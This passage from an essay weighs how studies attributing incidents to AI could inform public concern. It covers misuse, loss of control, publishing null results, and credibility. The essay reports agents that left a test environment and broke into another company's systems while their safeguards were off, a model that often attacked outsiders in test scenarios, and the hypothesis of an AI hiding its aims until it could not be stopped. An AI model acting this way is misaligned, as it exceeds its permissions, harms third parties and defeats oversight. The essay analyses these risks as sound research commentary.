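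The objection is weaker when the catastrophe is deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses AI to rob an exchange and an attacker who uses it to shut down a power grid need some of the same capabilities, so a study showing that AI made the robbery much easier would be relevant to the larger danger. Misuse is also what more Americans say they fear. Present AI harms might also contribute indirectly to a catastrophe they don't resemble. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) considers how AI could affect dangers that come from other sources. For example, convincing AI-generated fake messages could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

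The best reply for loss of control is that agents sometimes act beyond their instructions, and these incidents resemble loss of control much more closely than fraud does. The Hugging Face agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to. If people had heard in 2020 that AI systems would do this, many would have counted it as a warning sign.

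The word "rogue" leaves out details that affect how strong a sign the incident was. Dubach describes a campaign of about 17,600 recorded actions over roughly four and a half days, and argues for separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and switched off filters used in its public products. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal set by the test. They showed that they could and would cross a boundary, but a lasting aim of their own would be much stronger evidence.

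People who expect AI to remain under control could also have predicted some lapses in tests with the safeguards off, so they would put the last fraction in the formula only a little above 1. People who expect loss of control would put it higher. Replaying the incident with the safeguards on could narrow that disagreement, because if the agents still broke out, the missing safeguards would explain little of the original incident.

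Even these incidents don't form a trend as steady as warming. In the UK AI Security Institute's invented scenarios, one Anthropic model often tried to attack outsiders, while its successor almost never did. A year with few incidents would not be very reassuring. An AI that concealed its aims until nobody could stop it would cause few incidents beforehand, so public concern that followed the incident count would be lowest when it was most needed.

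### Revealing a neglected danger or correcting alarm

People who think the public underrates AI risk see attribution as a way to make a neglected danger visible. They can cite the 6% of voters who treat AI as a top issue, and focus groups that dismissed a warning until they heard about a real event. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for engaging the public through harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. *Big bang, low bar* defends attention to extreme risks against a *Nature* editorial that called such talk fearmongering. It argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. On that view, an incident only has to make the possibility of catastrophe hard to dismiss, not prove that catastrophe is likely.

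Others think the public overrates AI risk. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge new and dreaded hazards as riskier, and AI is both. After a large theft or a round of layoffs, reporters may blame AI before anyone has investigated, as some did with Binance. A study could then find that AI's role was small, and people could focus on causes such as reused passwords or weak demand.

Attribution studies can reduce alarm about AI only if teams also publish null results. Suppose newspapers blame AI for 100 incidents, and it substantially raised the odds of 30 of them. A team studies all 100 and publishes the 30 positive findings but only 10 of the other 70, because editors find those dull. Readers see 40 studies, 75% of which find that AI substantially raised the odds, when the true figure is 30%. The published studies then increase alarm even though each one is correct. The team could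 prevent this by announcing which incidents it will study before it knows the results, and then publishing all of its findings. World Weather Attribution's study of the Madagascar drought is a good precedent for publishing a null result.

Inconclusive results also need careful wording, so that readers don't mistake them for findings that AI made little difference. Such results would probably be common while the logs are privately held. Even a correct finding that AI made little difference could mislead, because readers may generalise too far, as participants did in the Yale experiments. People told that AI had little to do with a theft might worry less about loss of control, which would be as unjustified as worrying more about it because AI contributed to a fraud.

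Exaggerating AI's role in incidents would hurt both people who want more public concern about AI and people who want to calm exaggerated fears. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an independent group would be valuable mainly because people might believe it when they don't believe the companies. If such a group announced that AI accounted for 80% of the risk of a theft and later revised that to 10%, sceptics would have good reason to doubt its next result. The rainfall estimate for Hurricane Florence was revised on a similar scale. ABC News reports that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and a retracted figure would make that charge easier to repeat. A group known for inflating AI's role also could not convincingly reassure anyone when it found that AI had played none.
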